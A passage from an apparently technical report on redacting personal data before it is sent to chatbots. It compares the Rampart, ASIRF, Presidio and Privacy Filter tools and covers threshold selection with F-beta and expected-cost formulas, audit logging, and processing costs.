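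A combined pipeline also needs a plan for when one part fails. Yashwant and colleagues advise using patterns alone if the name model does not load, because leaking some names is better than leaking everything. Stantchev's filter instead blocks the payment, because delaying a payment does less harm than sending a name to a company with no duty to protect it. Blocking is safer when the task can be delayed.

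### Rampart: redaction in the browser

Rampart replaces personal data with numbered placeholders before a message leaves the user's device, then restores the real values in the chatbot's reply. The National Design Studio, a US government office, released it in June 2026. *Introducing Rampart* (Groot and Coristine, 2026) describes a set of rules combined with MiniLM, a small language model converted into a token classifier.

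The download is 14.7 MB, and redaction takes a median of 3.9 ms in a browser that can use the computer's graphics chip. The announcement compares the share of private values that each tool removed from 30,000 texts in seven European languages.

| Tool | Size | Private values removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rampart | 14.7 MB | 98.4% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | about 2.8 GB | 97.4% |
| GLiNER small | about 600 MB | 94.2% |
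| BERT-small trained on PII | about 29 MB | 81.5% |
| Presidio | about 13 MB | 65.0% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | cloud service | 63.8% |

The test texts came from the AI4Privacy collection, which also supplied about 1.4 million of Rampart's training texts. The collection was generated from templates, so the test favours Rampart over tools that had not trained on it. The models that Garza and colleagues trained on AI4Privacy text lost 25 to 30 points of recall on other English text.

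The announcement also overstates what the rules do by listing phone, bank account and government identity numbers among the data they handle. According to the model card, which Interfaze's *Rampart* reproduces, the rules cover only Social Security numbers, card numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses. The model has to find the others, and it found about 68% of government-style identifiers in a separate test.

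The card reports a more serious weakness with names. In 1,875 short chat messages that differed only in the name, Rampart found nearly every name in Latin letters but only 13.7% of those in other scripts. It found 2.4% of the Russian names and 4.8% of the Arabic ones. The developers warn against relying on Rampart alone for people who often type names in non-Latin scripts.

Rampart keeps cities, states, ZIP codes, dates and ages, because a chatbot may need them to work out what help someone is entitled to. It would leave "Memphis" and "17 April" in Ines's message, which the crew needs. But it would also leave a full date of birth beside a ZIP code, and those two details plus gender identify most Americans. Rampart converts text to lower case before the model processes it, so only the surrounding words can distinguish the name Jack from a pallet jack.

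### ASIRF: looking up what counts as sensitive

ASIRF, by Priyadarshini and Ghanem, uses a language model throughout to identify a text's field, look up definitions of sensitive data for that field in a database, and extract the values that match them. One version makes a separate model call for each step, and the other does all three in one call. An organisation can add a new type of data by writing a definition, without retraining.

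The researchers tested ten open models on eight datasets and report that ASIRF had higher recall than Privacy Filter in 68 of the 80 combinations, counting those where either version of ASIRF did better. In the published scores, the three-call version alone did better in 63 and the one-call version in 64, so splitting the work into separate calls brings no general benefit.

The gain depends on the type of text. On finance documents, the three-call version with Ministral 14B scored an F1 of 0.622, compared with 0.386 for Privacy Filter. On general personal data, Privacy Filter scored slightly higher, at 0.861 compared with 0.850. ASIRF took about 5 seconds per text with one representative model, so it makes more sense for specialised documents than for ordinary names and phone numbers.

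### Choosing a threshold

Lowering a threshold catches more personal data and removes more harmless text. The F-beta score lets an organisation state how much more it values recall than precision. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) gives the general formula:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A β of 1 gives F1, and a β of 2 gives the F2 score that Microsoft recommends for Presidio. Written in terms of counts, the formula is:

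F-beta = (1 + β²) × TP / ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP)

The leaks (FN) have a weight of β², so F2 treats one leak as seriously as four false alarms, not two.

An expected-cost formula is more direct, because the organisation sets the weights itself:

cost = cost of a leak × number of leaks + cost of a lost word × number of lost words

*SecureBank* (2025), a paper on bank fraud, uses this formula with weights of 50 and 1, which it describes as an assumption. The researchers tried every possible threshold on one set of data, chose the one with the lowest weighted total, and applied it once to separate test data.

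Suppose the company's messages contain 1,000 personal items, and it tests a detector at three thresholds. If it plans to give the messages to outside researchers, it puts the cost of a leak at $50, because it cannot recall the data, and the cost of a wrongly removed word at $1. If the messages will become internal work orders, a leaked name costs $1 because the crew already knows most of the staff, but a wrongly removed machine name or date costs $5 because somebody has to phone the depot.

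| Threshold | Leaks | Lost words | F1 | F2 | Cost, outside researchers | Cost, work orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 150 | 50 | 0.895 | 0.867 | $7,550 | $400 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 150 | 0.900 | 0.923 | $3,150 | $810 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 900 | 0.681 | 0.833 | $1,900 | $4,520 |

F1 and F2 are both highest at a threshold of 0.5, but that isn't the cheapest threshold in either case. A threshold of 0.5 is cheapest whenever a leak costs between about 1.1 and 19 times as much as a lost word, so the company doesn't need exact costs to decide whether its own ratio is in that range.

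If a detector's scores are true probabilities, the best threshold follows from the costs alone:

threshold = cost of a lost word / (cost of a lost word + cost of a leak)

*Bayesian Adversarial Privacy* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an attacker for whom missing a sensitive record is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The attacker treats a record as harmless only if the odds that it is harmless are better than ten to one, so the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The formula gives a threshold of 2% for the outside researchers and 83% for the work orders.

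Rampart uses a threshold of 0.4 for every type its model detects, which its developers describe as favouring recall. If its scores were true probabilities, that would be the right threshold for someone who thinks a leak is only 1.5 times as bad as a wrongly removed word.

Presidio's scores aren't probabilities, and its threshold often has little effect. When Stantchev raised it from 0.3 to 0.7, F1 fell only from 0.899 to 0.898. Most of the pattern findings had a fixed score of 0.85. The name that spaCy found in Microsoft's 2019 log had the same score, so a threshold may not separate likely names from doubtful ones.

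Changing the threshold does not help the tool catch a detail it does not score, such as Ines's last sentence. OpenAI warns users to test Privacy Filter's default settings on their own kind of text before relying on them. The test should use some documents to choose the threshold and others to measure the errors, as Hsu and Berlin did when they compared detectors on exact spans.

### Audit, repeatability and cost

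The times in this table come from different texts and computers, so only the large differences are meaningful.

| Method | What an auditor can examine | Same result on a second run | Time per text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patterns and checksums | The rule that matched | Yes, with the same version | 0.2 ms |
| Presidio or spaCy for names | The label, but no reason for it | Yes, with the same version | 13–38 ms |
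| Token classifiers on a graphics card | The label and its score | Very likely, with the same version and settings | 20–174 ms |
| Prompted language model | An explanation that the model generated | Not guaranteed | about 5 seconds |
| Human reviewer | The reviewer's notes | Not guaranteed | minutes |

Hsu and Berlin timed four token classifiers on 600 real chats. Cisco's own model, with 141 million parameters, took a median of 19.9 ms and used 0.33 GB of graphics memory. Privacy Filter was the slowest, with a median of 173.9 ms, and used 6.25 GB.

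An audit log should not become another copy of the personal data. Stantchev's filter logs every decision with the time, the outcome and the redacted web address. Each entry also includes a code calculated from the previous entry, so an auditor can tell if somebody has altered the log. A company that uses a language model for doubtful cases can log the model's answers in the same way and reuse them when an identical text appears again, which removes some of the variation between runs.

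Language models are now cheap enough that price rarely determines the choice of tool. *CASHEWS* (2026), a paper on malware detection, lists 2026 prices for three small models. The table applies those prices to a million documents, each with 1,500 word pieces of text and 500 of instructions. The assumed output per document is 200 word pieces for a list of findings and 1,500 for a rewritten document.

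| Model | Listing the personal data | Rewriting the document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 nano | $180 | $700 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $336 | $700 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $640 | $2,200 |

Models that reason before answering produce more text and cost more. These prices don't measure accuracy. Larger pipelines can cost far more. The system in *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026), which also analyses drawings, cost $0.046 per document, or $46,000 per million.

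The fast hybrid would need about 43 hours on one processor core for the same million documents, if its running time grows in proportion to document length. Renting the core would cost a few dollars.

Human review is by far the largest expense. If a reviewer needs five minutes per document and costs $30 an hour, checking 1% of the million documents costs $25,000. Halving the number of false alarms sent to reviewers would therefore save much more money than switching to a cheaper language model.
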